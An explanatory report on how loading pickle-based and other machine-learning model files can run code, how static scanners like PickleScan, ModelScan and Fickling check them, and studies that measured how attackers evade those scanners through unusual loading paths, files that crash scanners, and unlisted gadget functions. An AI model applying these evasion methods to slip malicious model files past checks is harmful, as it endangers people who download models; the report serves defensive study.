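# Detecting Malicious Model Files: How Scanners Hold Up Against Evasion, and What Dynamic Analysis Adds

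## Model files that can run code, and how scanners check them

A trained machine-learning model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, and a description of how to combine them. Developers save a model as a model file to keep or share it, and a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow later loads the file into memory. Much of this sharing happens on model hubs, public sites where people upload and download models. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest hub, has over 2.5 million models and 13 million users.

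In several common formats, loading a model file can run functions chosen by whoever made the file. An attacker can use this to steal passwords or take over the machine, so hubs and careful users check files before they trust them. A static scanner reads the file without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the model in an isolated environment and judges it by what it does to the system. How well either method holds up against evasion depends a good deal on the file formats, above all pickle.

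### How loading a pickle runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for storing objects. It can hold almost any object in a running Python program, including objects of types that a library defines, whereas a simpler format such as JSON can by default hold only text, numbers, lists and a few other basic types. This convenience made pickle the usual way to save PyTorch models. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, about 44.9% of them contained a pickle model, and those that had only pickle models were downloaded more than 400 million times a month.

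The pickle format is general because a pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, whereas most formats hold a description of it. Python contains a small interpreter, the pickle machine, that carries out these instructions in order. Its working memory is a stack, a pile of values that instructions can add to or take from. At the last instruction, the machine returns the value on top of the stack to Python as the loaded object.

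The instructions for plain data are simple. *Pickle Scanning*, a page in Hugging Face's user documentation, breaks down the pickle of a single sentence of text. The first two instructions give the format version and the length of what follows. The next three put the text on the stack, save it for possible reuse, and end the pickle. None of the instructions refers to a function.

An object of a library's own type needs more than that. Python's *pickle* documentation explains that the format records a function or class only by its name and the name of its module (a file of Python code), without storing the code itself. The computer that loads the pickle must already have that module. To rebuild the object, the pickle machine imports the module, looks up the name, and calls what it finds with arguments stored in the file. A library's author can choose the function by writing a special method,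 `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments when a program saves the object. Kellas and colleagues describe a sensible use of this mechanism, in which the `__reduce__` method of a tensor type (a tensor is an array of numbers) names a function that reads weights from a file. But the format does not limit which function a file may name, and people can make a pickle without a library's saving routine, as Python's developers did when they wrote one by hand for the documentation.

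A harmless example shows each step. Written out as a list of instructions, it reads:

```
GLOBAL       'builtins print'
BINUNICODE   'hello world'
TUPLE1
REDUCE
STOP
```

`GLOBAL` names a module and a function in it. The machine imports `builtins`, the module that holds Python's basic functions, and puts its `print` function on the stack. `BINUNICODE` pushes the text "hello world", the argument for `print`. `TUPLE1` wraps the text in a one-item tuple, the form a call expects. `REDUCE` takes the function and the tuple off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back. The call prints "hello world" on the screen. `STOP` ends the run, and the machine returns the top of the stack, which here is `None`, Python's empty value, because `print` has no result to return.

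All five steps happen during loading, before the user has asked the model to do anything, and they work equally well with functions more dangerous than `print`. A pickle can refer to functions but cannot define new ones. According to Hugging Face's documentation, this restriction helps little because Python's built-in functions `eval` and `exec` run text as program code. A file that names one of them and supplies the text can do whatever Python can do. A demonstration on the same page puts extra instructions of this kind in front of an ordinary pickle. Loading the file prints a taunting message and then returns the original data intact. A victim of a real attack could likewise end up with a model that works normally and have no reason to look further.

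Instructions other than `REDUCE` can also run code. Kellas and colleagues list `NEWOBJ`, which creates an object of a named class, and `BUILD`, which changes an object's attributes. Even an import can be enough, because Python runs a module's code when it first imports it. All these routes require the file to name a module and a function or class somewhere, which is why scanners concentrate on names.

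Pickle's ability to run code is a long-known part of how the format works. Python's pickle documentation warns at the top that a pickle can execute arbitrary code and advises readers to "only unpickle data you trust", and Kellas and colleagues trace public discussion of the danger back to 2011. Model hubs made the hazard common because they exist to let people load files made by strangers.

### Other formats

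How much a file can do depends on how much its format can express. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared the formats that five widely used frameworks recommend. The main cases, with two formats for weights alone added at the end, are these:

| Format | What the file holds | How it could run code |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch file, loaded without restrictions | Pickle inside a ZIP archive | By design: the pickle can call any function it can import |
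| joblib (common with scikit-learn) | Pickle, sometimes compressed | By design, in the same way |
| Keras, older HDF5 files | Weights, structure, sometimes Python code | By design: stored code can run on loading |
| Keras, newer `.keras` files | JSON description and weights, sometimes Python code | Stored code runs if the user switches "safe mode" off |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Graph of operations, and weights | Through TensorFlow's own operations, some of which reach files or the network |
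| ONNX | Graph of predefined operations, and weights | Only through a limited set of operations |
| safetensors, GGUF | Mainly weights | The format has no instruction for calling a function |

Keras and TensorFlow model files can run code without containing a pickle. Keras describes a model as a series of layers, and one type, the Lambda layer, wraps Python code that the model's developer wrote. Saving the model saves that code in compiled form. In the newer format, a setting called safe mode blocks Lambda layers by default. If it is turned off, the code runs when Keras loads the file.

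A TensorFlow SavedModel holds a graph, which is a network of elementary operations, such as multiplying two matrices, that TensorFlow carries out when someone uses the model. Most are arithmetic, but a few read or write files. The documentation for Protect AI's scanner, *ModelScan*, describes a model with one operation that reads files and one that writes them, which together could copy a user's cloud credentials to another place. Such a file names no Python function. Its harmful operations can also run only during inference, when the model processes an input, so that loading the file reveals nothing. A scanner cannot simply reject every operation of this kind, because ordinary models rely on the same parts of the framework (Ali and Case, 2026, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*). As of 2025 Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack that had used SavedModel or ONNX in this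 way; almost all the malicious models that researchers had found on Hugging Face were pickles.

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer replacement. A safetensors file encodes only the values of the weights, so a loader needs very few operations to read it. Independent auditors have examined the format. GGUF, released in August 2023, is designed for fast loading of large language models. With formats this simple, the model's structure has to come from somewhere else, usually a library the user has already installed.

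Moving to safetensors removes the danger specific to pickle, but only if the user loads the safetensors file. Many repositories offer both formats. Kellas and colleagues note that developers who convert a model often keep the old pickle file for compatibility with older software.

Files that don't use pickle can also be unsafe. Digregorio and colleagues looked for weaknesses in formats that describe a complete model as data, for instance in JSON, and that their makers promote as secure. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities that let a file execute arbitrary code, including the first officially recognised ones in Keras's safe mode. To restore a whole model, including its layers and custom types, the loader has to turn names in the file into working Python objects, which is the same step that makes pickle dangerous. The loader may do this more carefully, but safety then depends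 on its code as well as on the format.

### What the attacker can do

Researchers in this field assume much the same threat. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) consider an untrusted contributor who can publish models on a hub but has no access to the victim's system. The attacker uploads a file, and the attack succeeds when someone loads it during ordinary work, such as trying the model out or training it further. Ali and Case add that the payload, the harmful code or command in the file, may act on loading or during inference, and that it runs with the privileges of the process that runs the model. It can therefore read what the user can read and connect to whatever the user's machine can reach. Payloads that researchers have found on Hugging Face collect system information, steal credentials or open a reverse shell, a connection that lets a remote attacker run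 commands on the victim's computer.

*Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a malicious developer from a trusted one whose account someone has hijacked. The common advice to load files only from people one trusts gives no protection against a hijacked account.

Ali and Case also assume that the attacker knows the weaknesses of the hub's scanners and can test a file against them before uploading it. This is realistic because PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling, the three tools that come up most often in this literature, are all free to download. An attacker can change a file until all three pass it. A high detection rate on old malicious files, whose makers did not try to hide anything, is therefore little evidence that a scanner will catch a new file from an attacker who does.

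Two related risks are separate from this threat. First, some repositories include ordinary Python files with the model, because a new design may need code that no library yet contains. A user who sets an option such as `trust_remote_code=True` agrees to run them. Siddiq and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from harmful code inside a stored model, and a scanner that reads only model files does not address it. Second, an attacker may tamper with the weights so that a model gives wrong or harmful answers. Such a model can do damage without calling any suspicious function, so searching for function names will not detect it.

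### How a static scanner reaches a verdict

A scanner must first find the pickle. A PyTorch file is a ZIP archive that holds the pickle among other entries, and joblib can compress its files in several ways. Liu and colleagues point out that files with the same extension can have different internal structures, and that the framework loads each structure through a different sequence of unpacking and decoding steps, called a loading path. A scanner has to repeat those steps correctly to inspect the same content the framework will load. If it does not recognise a container, it cannot reach the instructions inside, however good its list of dangerous functions is.

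The scanner next disassembles the file, turning the raw bytes into a readable list of instructions like the one above. Python includes a tool for this, *pickletools*, and its documentation recommends the tool for files from untrusted sources because it does not execute the pickle. The scanner then collects every module and function that the file would import. This is easy with `GLOBAL`, because the instruction contains the name. The newer `STACK_GLOBAL` takes its names from the stack, where earlier instructions put them, so the scanner has to work out what the stack would hold at that point without running anything. For the hello-world pickle, the resulting list has one entry, `print` from the module `builtins`.

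Finally, the scanner compares that list with one its developers drew up in advance, usually ignoring everything else about the file. *SafePickle* (2026), which proposes a scanner based on machine learning, describes most existing scanners as taking this shallow approach of looking only at imports, and partly attributes their tendency to label benign models as malicious to it. A function's name is weak evidence because the same function for opening files can load a vocabulary or read a private key. Ali and Case stress that only the arguments and the effects at run time distinguish the two.

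PickleScan and ModelScan both work this way. In the example on PickleScan's PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, the tool opens a PyTorch archive on Hugging Face, finds the pickle inside and reports that it imports `eval`. PickleScan is made for pickle and formats that contain it. ModelScan, which Protect AI modeled on PickleScan, also reads HDF5 files and TensorFlow SavedModels, where it looks for unsafe operations as well as unsafe functions. It ranks its findings on a four-level scale from low to critical.

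PickleScan and ModelScan can both report outcomes other than clean or malicious. PickleScan exits with one of three codes, which mean no malware found, malware found, or scan failed. ModelScan has separate codes for a failed scan and for a run in which the user gave it no file of a supported type. These outcomes are easy to overlook, but a failed scan gives no evidence about whether the file is safe. If a hub or a company's automatic checks accept every file that doesn't produce a warning, an attacker can get a malicious file through by making the scanner fail, without having to deceive it.

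### Which list, and which mistakes

The lists come in two basic kinds. A denylist contains functions or modules considered dangerous, and everything else passes. PickleScan and ModelScan mainly work this way. Python has few truly dangerous basic functions, and a file that names one outright is easy to catch. But Liu and colleagues explain that a great many ordinary functions in Python's own modules and in popular libraries call those basic functions internally. Someone who picks the right arguments can use such a function, called a gadget, to reach a dangerous operation. To catch every gadget, a denylist would have to cover every library that a victim might have installed, including libraries that change from month to month. Denylists therefore typically miss malicious files, though they can also flag a harmless model that uses a listed function for a legitimate purpose.

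Developers can add each new gadget to the list after somebody reports it, but the list always lags behind new discoveries. *PYSEC-2026-456*, a 2026 entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, covers versions of PickleScan before 1.0.4. Rather than just adding to the list, it recommends treating unknown imports as dangerous by default or switching to an allowlist.

An allowlist names the functions that its developers consider safe, and the scanner flags any file that uses anything else, including unknown gadgets. *Fickling* is a decompiler, which turns pickle instructions back into readable Python code, and Trail of Bits, the security company behind it, later added a model file scanner that uses an allowlist. According to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), the developers built the allowlist from 3,000 pickle files in the most popular Hugging Face repositories.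 In their own test, the scanner caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones.

That is a very good result, but it comes from the tool's makers, and there is reason to expect more false alarms on less popular models because the list reflects what popular models import. A model from a small research group with its own library may import things that none of those 3,000 files did. Liu and colleagues argue that general-purpose scanners of this type produce many false alarms, and that a single stable allowlist for the whole field is impractical because each framework needs different functions and keeps adding new ones. Trail of Bits' figures suggest that the problem is smaller than this for mainstream models, but do not show how large it is for others.

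Hugging Face uses both kinds of list. Its import scan, one of several checks that the hub runs on uploads, shows the functions that a pickle names next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious. When a function is on neither list, the user must decide whether to trust it, and Liu and colleagues argue that most users lack the knowledge to do so. Hugging Face states in its documentation that the scan is not foolproof, that it maintains the lists on a best-effort basis, and that users remain responsible for checking files.

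Kellas and colleagues show how much work this responsibility can involve. Hugging Face's scan had marked some imports as suspicious in a model that recognises names in English text, which was made with the flair library and had been downloaded more than a million times. To check the warning, the researchers went through the pickle's operations by hand, then read flair's source code to see whether the library would be expected to produce them. They found that the model was harmless. Few people who want to try a model will do that much work, and those who have seen several false alarms may well stop reading the warnings.

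A restricted loader also applies an allowlist, but does so while the framework is reading the file. Each time a pickle names a function or class, the pickle machine calls a routine, `find_class`, to fetch it, and a programmer can replace that routine with a stricter one. The example in Python's documentation permits five harmless built-in types and stops with an error at anything else, so the hello-world pickle would fail at its first instruction, before `print` reached the stack. PyTorch's weights-only mode does the same on a larger scale, permitting tensors, basic Python types and a small set of PyTorch's own functions. PyTorch introduced this mode in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6.

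A restricted loader has an advantage over any separate scanner because the same program checks each name and acts on it. A scanner and a framework read the file separately, so if they interpret it differently, the scanner may approve something other than what the framework will load. A restricted loader also stops loading when it finds an unlisted function, rather than issuing a warning that users could miss.

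Weights-only mode can refuse harmless models. Kellas and colleagues selected the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle models and compared the functions named in each file with those the mode permits. Of the 1,426 repositories they could examine, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that the mode would refuse. Those 219 repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in one month. Many of the functions missing from the allowlist came from major libraries such as NumPy. Users can extend the allowlist by hand, but they have to judge each addition themselves. Some libraries avoid the problem by switching the protection off. Flair does this, so anyone who loads the name-recognition model through flair's own routine gets no benefit from PyTorch's safer default.

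Strict allowlists can also be evaded. Pradhan and colleagues report an attack that passes both allowlist-based scanners and PyTorch's weights-only mode. Broadly, it works because these checks approve a name, but the computer runs whatever code that name refers to at that moment. An allowlist is safe only while each approved name refers to the code it was approved for. Allowlists are still harder to evade than denylists, which an attacker can get past by finding one dangerous function missing from the list.

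### Measuring a scanner's errors

Since scanners can err in two directions, no single number describes how good one is. Suppose that a tester collects 1,000 model files and knows which are malicious. These labels are the ground truth. The tester then runs a scanner on all of them. The counts here are invented:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign files | 45 | 855 | 900 |
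| All files | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Suppose a scanner checks 100 malicious files and 900 benign ones, and flags 80 of the malicious files and 45 of the benign ones. Its recall, the share of malicious files it flags, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of benign files it flags, is 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, is 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall matters most to someone worried about infection, and precision matters most to whoever has to investigate the alarms. Trail of Bits measured a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 1% for Fickling.

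Unlike the other two measures, precision depends on prevalence, the share of all files in a collection that are malicious, which is 10% in the table. If the same scanner, with the same recall and false-positive rate, checks a collection of 100,000 files of which 10 are malicious, it will flag 8 of those 10 and about 5,000 harmless files, and its precision will fall from 64% to less than 0.2%. A hub that is given a scanner's precision without the prevalence behind it can therefore learn almost nothing about how many false alarms to expect.

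Recall also depends on how the tester counts failed scans. Suppose the scanner finished examining only 10 of the 20 malicious files in the "passed" column and stopped with an error on the other 10. If the tester leaves out the 10 failed scans, recall rises from 80% to 89% (80 of 90), although the scanner still detects the same 80 files. Whether a failed scan should count as a miss depends on what happens to the file afterwards. If a hub publishes the file anyway, the failure should count as a miss.

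The 15.4% that Kellas and colleagues found for weights-only mode is a share of repositories, not a false-positive rate, and one refused file is enough to count a repository that holds several. The researchers also compared names without reviewing whether each model was benign. Establishing ground truth takes a lot of work because it requires that kind of review, which for the flair model alone meant reading the pickle and the library's source code.

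## Systematic searches for what static scanners miss

To test how well a scanner handles evasion, researchers have to look for harmful files that it fails to flag. Most have reported only one or a few evasion tricks at a time. Liu and colleagues searched systematically, using an analysis framework they call PickleCloak. They released a preprint in August 2025 and presented the final version at USENIX Security a year later.

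PickleCloak covers both the loading path that leads to the pickle and the function that the pickle calls when it runs. An attacker can choose these independently, and a gap in the scanner's coverage of either is enough to let a harmful file through.

### Loading paths that scanners do not follow

The researchers took a list of 43 frameworks from the catalogue of Protect AI's bug bounty programme for flaws in model files. They used CodeQL, which traces calls and data through program code, to look for chains of calls from a framework's public loading functions to Python's pickle-loading routines. Some frameworks reach pickle only through another framework's loader, so the researchers repeated the search with loaders such as PyTorch's as additional end points.

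The search found such chains in five frameworks: NumPy, joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras (which the study counts as one) and NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for building generative models. The researchers also read through the frameworks where CodeQL had found nothing, in case it had missed any. A chain of calls shows only that a pickle might run. To confirm that it does, they read the code along each chain, worked out what the framework does to the file before the pickle machine receives it, and built a working test file. They ended up with 22 loading paths, each with its own sequence of unpacking and decoding steps.

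There are so many loading paths because frameworks have good reasons to wrap pickles in other formats. Developers use archives to bundle weights with configuration files, and compression to save space when models are large. Frameworks also continue to support old formats. PyTorch still reads the tar-based archives it deprecated in version 1.6, though it no longer writes them. Joblib can undo six kinds of compression, and NeMo inherits the loading paths of both joblib and PyTorch because it packs their files into its own archive.

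Liu and colleagues then tested four scanners: PickleScan 0.0.26, ModelScan 0.8.5, and two online services that check files on Hugging Face, one run by the hub and one by Protect AI. Pradhan and colleagues describe the two downloadable tools as open-source variants of the two online ones. Every file in this part of the test called a well-known function for running system commands, so if a scanner missed a file, it had probably never reached the pickle.

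Nineteen of the 22 paths got past all four scanners. Protect AI's service did best, but it handled only three, and not all of those completely. Partial coverage was common. Hugging Face's own scanner, for instance, could find a pickle in a PyTorch ZIP archive but not in the ZIP-based files that NumPy and Keras produce. All of these gaps exist because the scanner unpacks less than the framework does.

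The figure of 19 in 22 counts paths, not files. The scanners read plain pickles and the standard PyTorch archive, so they may well open most of the pickle models on a hub. But this offers little reassurance, because the attacker chooses which path a malicious file uses.

### Files that make a scanner stop

Even on a path that a scanner supports, a slightly malformed file can make the scanner stop with an error while the framework still loads the model. ReversingLabs, a security company, had described such cases informally. Liu and colleagues developed a procedure for finding them, which they call exception-directed programming (an exception is an error signal that ends a program unless the program handles it). They listed the places where a scanner, or a library it depends on, raises an error. For each error, they tried to make a file that triggers it, and kept the file only if the framework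 still loaded it and ran the code inside.

This produced nine cases. Two are in logic that PickleScan and ModelScan share, one is in ModelScan alone, and six are in Python's built-in ZIP library. Both scanners use that library, but PyTorch has its own ZIP reader, which can read damaged archives that Python's library rejects. Seven of the nine evaded all four scanners.

One of the shared errors concerns `STACK_GLOBAL`, the instruction that takes a module and function name from the stack. When the scanners looked back for the two names, they miscounted, found only one, and quit. *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025), an entry in GitLab's public database of security advisories, describes what appears to be the same flaw, which affected PickleScan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanner. PickleScan's maintainer fixed it in version 0.0.27.

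Whether this kind of evasion succeeds depends partly on what people do when a scan fails. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) recommends that an organisation remove a model if its scan fails for any reason. The same policy would help with unfamiliar containers, provided the scanner reports that it could not read them. It would also reject some harmless files, though Liu and colleagues did not measure how many of those make these scanners fail.

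### Functions missing from the list

In the second half of the search, the researchers looked for gadgets in code that a victim is very likely to have installed, namely Python's built-in modules and the scientific libraries NumPy, SymPy and Pandas. They found 1,785 functions that contain a dangerous call, but most were useless as gadgets because the caller couldn't control the input to that call.

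PickleCloak removed those with data-flow analysis. For each function, it builds a graph of which values influence which others, then checks whether the caller's arguments can reach the arguments of the dangerous call. This left 447 candidates. The researchers checked a random sample of 150 by hand, and all of them had the data flow the tool found. They also checked 150 of the discarded functions and found eight that might have been usable. If that rate holds for all 1,338 discarded functions, the filter lost about 70 candidates, so the final count of gadgets is probably too low.

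A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then received each candidate's source code and data flow and wrote code to exploit it. A separate program ran the exploit and checked whether it had the intended effect, such as running a command. If the attempt failed, the model received the error message and tried again. The run-time check matters because a language model can easily write an exploit that looks right but does nothing. The researchers manually reviewed the 108 attempts that passed the check and confirmed 104 of them.

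They recovered 16 more gadgets from cases where the model had failed and found another 13 by including dangerous operations that the original search had left out, bringing the total to 133. About half can run arbitrary code, and most of the others read or write files. Four are harmless alone but help an attacker reach other functions without using a lookup function that all the scanners block.

The researchers tested each gadget in a plain pickle, which all four scanners can read. ModelScan missed every gadget, PickleScan and Hugging Face's scanner each missed 98%, and Protect AI's service missed 89%.

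The search targeted functions that scanners do not list, so a miss rate near 100% was almost guaranteed, and it does not mean that PickleScan would catch only 2% of malicious files in general. The more informative results are that a largely automated search of just four bodies of code found more than a hundred usable functions, and that most of them also worked against Protect AI's service. The researchers could not see that service's source code, as they could with the open-source tools. Hugging Face's list of imports would still show users each function's name, but Liu and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because many of the names look harmless.

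### Independent discoveries and their fixes

Other researchers have found the same weaknesses in different ways. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes four flaws that the security company reported in PickleScan. In one, the denylist lacked a function that an attacker could use to install a malicious package. In another, the scanner identified pickles inside an archive by their file extensions, so it skipped a pickle with an unusual extension. The other two involved ZIP archives with inconsistent or altered header information, which PyTorch still loaded. PickleScan's maintainer had fixed all four by version 0.0.23, released in March 2025.

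JFrog, which itself sells model scanning, reported three more flaws in PickleScan in June 2025. PickleScan again relied on file extensions: given a plain pickle with an extension typical of PyTorch, it tried to read the file as a PyTorch archive and failed, whereas PyTorch checked the contents and loaded it. A wrong checksum in a ZIP archive also stopped the scanner but not PyTorch. Finally, PickleScan listed a module as dangerous but did not recognise its submodules, so it rated a harmful import "suspicious" instead of "dangerous". This flaw was less serious than the other two because a cautious user would still have seen a warning. The maintainer fixed all three in version 0.0.31, about two months after JFrog's report.

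PickleScan's denylist has needed repeated fixes. It blocked the usual functions for overwriting files but not another standard module that could also overwrite them, according to GitLab's *GHSA-m273-6v24-x4m4* (2025). GitLab's *GHSA-g38g-8gr9-h9xp* (2026) reports that in March 2026, after more than a year of such reports, the denylist in version 1.0.3 still omitted at least seven modules in Python's standard library that can directly run commands or code. The scanner gave a clean result for files that used them.

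GitLab's *GHSA-vvpj-8cmc-gx39* (2026), published the same day, describes a more serious flaw. PickleScan's denylist omitted a function that could fetch any other function from a piece of text. An attacker could use it to reach everything on the denylist without any listed name appearing where PickleScan looked for names, which made the other entries useless. Version 1.0.4 fixed both problems.

*Free Hugs*, an undated post by the security company Checkmarx, describes a search for scanner gaps from the attacker's side. Its researcher found that PickleScan's blocklist lacked a function in a Python debugging module and reported it, and the maintainer promptly added it. The researcher then found another missing function in the standard library, and after that one in PyTorch. ModelScan's developers copied PickleScan's fixes, so the two blocklists had much the same gaps.

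Fickling's denylist has had gaps similar to those in its allowlist. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22609* (2026) reported in January that several high-risk modules were missing, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2149* (2026) lists others that were still absent from version 0.1.10. The allowlist should have made these omissions less serious, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14535* (2026) reports that the allowlist check never took effect in versions up to 0.1.11. An earlier check marked every import as already reported, and the allowlist check skipped marked imports, though each check worked when run alone. Trail of Bits fixed the error in version 0.1.12.

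### Whether patching is enough

A defender of static scanning can fairly call this ordinary software maintenance, in which researchers report a flaw, the maintainer fixes it, and the trick stops working. PickleScan went through 14 releases between the version that Liu and colleagues tested and version 1.0.4 of March 2026, according to the release list on piwheels' *picklescan* page. Protect AI paid the researchers $12,000 in bounties and added their gadgets to its online scanner.

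Framework developers can also help by closing a loading path so that scanners don't have to check it, but they have been less willing. Keras closed one in version 3.9.0. The developers of TorchServe, a tool for running PyTorch models on servers, replied that the reported behaviour was an intended feature. NVIDIA closed one path in NeMo but postponed closing the other for a year because doing so would have made the program unusable.

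Ali and Case (2026) tested how far patching has progressed by running newer versions of the static scanners on 25 variants from Liu and colleagues' study (15 functions and 10 loading paths). They also included ModelAudit, a static scanner that the earlier study had not tested. Of the 15 functions, ModelScan caught 7, PickleScan 11, ModelAudit 14 and Fickling all 15.

Those totals make the scanners look somewhat better than they are, because five of the 15 functions are notorious and have been on denylists for years, and every scanner caught all five. The table separates them from the other ten.

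| Scanner | Notorious functions caught (of 5) | Less obvious functions caught (of 10) | Loading paths caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan 0.8.8 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| PickleScan 1.0.4 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| ModelAudit 0.2.45 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Fickling 0.1.11 | 5 | 10 | 3 |

Patching has clearly helped with functions. PickleScan caught all the less obvious ones from Python's standard library, and its four misses were all in third-party scientific libraries. This roughly fits a maintainer who works through reports about Python first and then faces an open-ended supply of third-party code. ModelScan has fallen well behind, catching only two of the ten. ModelAudit missed only one function, which made it hang without returning a verdict.

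Fickling's perfect score is weak evidence that it can tell gadgets from harmless code. In a separate test by Ali and Case, the same version flagged all 252 harmless files, and a tool that flags everything will catch every gadget. The allowlist also had no effect in that version, 0.1.11, so the retest can't show how well a working allowlist would do.

Scanners have improved much less on loading paths. All four missed all five compressed joblib files, a class of evasion that the preprint had described in August 2025. ModelScan also missed the pickle in a standard PyTorch archive, which is odd because Liu and colleagues had found that an earlier version could read such archives. Ali and Case used a different payload, which reads a private key, so ModelScan may have opened the archive but not recognised the function inside. If so, some of the failures in the last column were caused by unrecognised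 functions rather than by loading paths.

Running all four scanners together would have caught 20 of the 25 variants, missing only the compressed joblib files. This supports using several tools, although the combination would also produce every scanner's false alarms. ModelShield, the dynamic analysis tool that Ali and Case built, detected all 25.

The retest also favors static scanners because all 25 variants came from work that was already public, so the developers had had a chance to prepare. An attacker who repeats the search on another library, or on a later version of the same one, will have gadgets that no developer has seen. PickleCloak automates most of this search, and its code is public. Language models have also become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws since the researchers ran DeepSeek-V3. Patching protects users against attackers who reuse published tricks,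 who may well be the majority, but it doesn't stop others from finding new ones.

A strict loader avoids much of the race between attackers and scanners. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that PyTorch's weights-only mode blocks their attacks, though it does not stop attacks that change the code behind an approved name. But NeMo, like flair, turns the mode off so that its models will load.

### Do attackers use these gaps?

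A file that passes a scanner and still runs its payload proves that the scanner has a gap. But the researchers made these files themselves, so even a large number of them can't be used to estimate how often attackers exploit the gap. The number of gadgets the researchers found also depends on where they looked, since a search of ten libraries would have found more than a search of three, with no change in the danger to users.

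To look for real cases, Liu and colleagues extracted the pickles from the 100 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 6 December 2025 and listed every import. None of the models used an unscannable loading path, a scanner error or a gadget. Four imported functions on neither of Hugging Face's lists, and a fifth had a warning from the hub because it used a listed function. All five turned out to be harmless.

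This result is reassuring about popular models, but they are among the last places one would expect to find an attack. The researchers themselves say that the malicious models others have found on the hub typically had fewer than 200 downloads. A sample of 100 popular models from established organisations could have contained no attacks even if attackers were using these techniques every week on obscure models.

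At least one attacker has used them. In March 2026, seven months after the preprint, someone uploaded a model to Hugging Face that hid a reverse shell behind PyTorch's old tar-based loading path. Ali and Case, who found the model, believe it is the first documented real-world use of that technique. The model had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners flagged it. In Ali and Case's later retest, ModelAudit was the only static scanner to catch a file that used the same path.

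## Tests on ordinary models with malicious code added

Liu and colleagues made most of their test files from scratch. They included no harmless files in their scanner tests, so their results can't show how often a scanner raises a false alarm. Another way to test scanners is to add harmful code to some real models, leave others clean, and scan them all. Pradhan and colleagues did this on a large scale in PickleBench, a benchmark they presented in July 2026 together with a family of attacks called ShadowPickle.

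### How the benchmark works

The researchers ranked text-generation models, the largest category on Hugging Face, by number of likes. They used the 3,000 most-liked models as benign controls and added malicious code to 1,000 models ranked from about 3,600 to 4,600. They skipped any model that Hugging Face's scanners had flagged.

The harmful code came from two public collections that security testers use. The researchers chose about 20 payloads, mostly reverse shells and commands that gather information about a computer. The reverse shells connected only to the local machine, so they could do no real damage. For each of three attack types, a program added one randomly chosen payload to each of the 1,000 models, which produced 3,000 malicious files. The program then checked that each file still loaded without errors and that the payload worked as intended. If either check failed, it discarded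 the file and tried again.

In the PyPI attack, the model file calls a function that runs commands. The function comes from a package that the victim has to install from PyPI, Python's public package index. In the external-module attack, the model file calls a function in a separate code file that the attacker supplies with the model. In the overwritten-module attack, the model file names only a standard Python type that allowlists permit, but the victim has already installed a package that replaces the code behind that name.

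The PyPI attack resembles the gadget attacks of Liu and colleagues, except that the victim has to install an unfamiliar package. However, suitable functions are much easier to find. Pradhan and colleagues searched PyPI for the word "execute" and picked packages that can run arbitrary code. The PyPI and external-module attacks also require the victim to switch off PyTorch's weights-only mode.

### What each tool flagged

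Pradhan and colleagues tested three static scanners, along with PyTorch's weights-only mode and ModelTracer, a dynamic tool that loads a model and monitors the resulting system calls.

| Tool | PyPI (of 1,000) | External module (of 1,000) | Overwritten module (of 1,000) | All malicious files (of 3,000) | Benign models flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan 0.0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
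| ModelScan 0.8.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling 0.1.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| Weights-only mode (PyTorch 2.9.1) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer 0.0.1 | 907 | 953 | 821 | 2,681 | 0 |

PickleScan and ModelScan found nothing because their denylists didn't include any of the functions the malicious files referenced. The tested version of PickleScan was several months out of date when the paper appeared, but a longer denylist would have helped only if it included the packages those functions came from.

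PickleScan's score of zero may also depend on what counts as a detection. Corgea, a software security company, points out that PickleScan labels unknown imports "suspicious" but doesn't count them as issues. If version 0.0.32 worked this way, a user who read the full output might have noticed that label on the PyPI and external-module files, but the overwritten-module files would still have looked normal.

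The two scanners' perfect record on benign models is weak evidence that they rarely raise false alarms. Pradhan and colleagues had already removed every model that Hugging Face's scanners flagged, and two of those scanners are online tools related to PickleScan and ModelScan. The test sample therefore lacked most models likely to cause a false alarm.

Fickling caught every malicious file, but it also flagged 94.5% of the benign ones. Half of the test files were malicious, so flagging every file would give a precision of 50%, and Fickling's was 51%. It judged only 142 of the 3,000 benign models to be safe. It crashed on another 24, which the researchers counted as correctly passed.

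Trail of Bits had reported almost the opposite, with 99% of clean files passing. The company had also made its malicious files by adding payloads to clean ones, so the method of infection doesn't explain the difference. More likely, the two teams ran different checks. On Fickling's PyPI page, Trail of Bits describes both a check of imports against an allowlist for machine-learning libraries and a general analysis that looks for several signs of malicious code. The company was testing the allowlist. Pradhan and colleagues also attribute Fickling's false alarms to unlisted imports, but the analysis they ran checks how data moves through the file as well, and most of the benign models failed that check too. Trail of Bits may also have tested on some of the same popular files it had used to build the allowlist, which would make its result look better.

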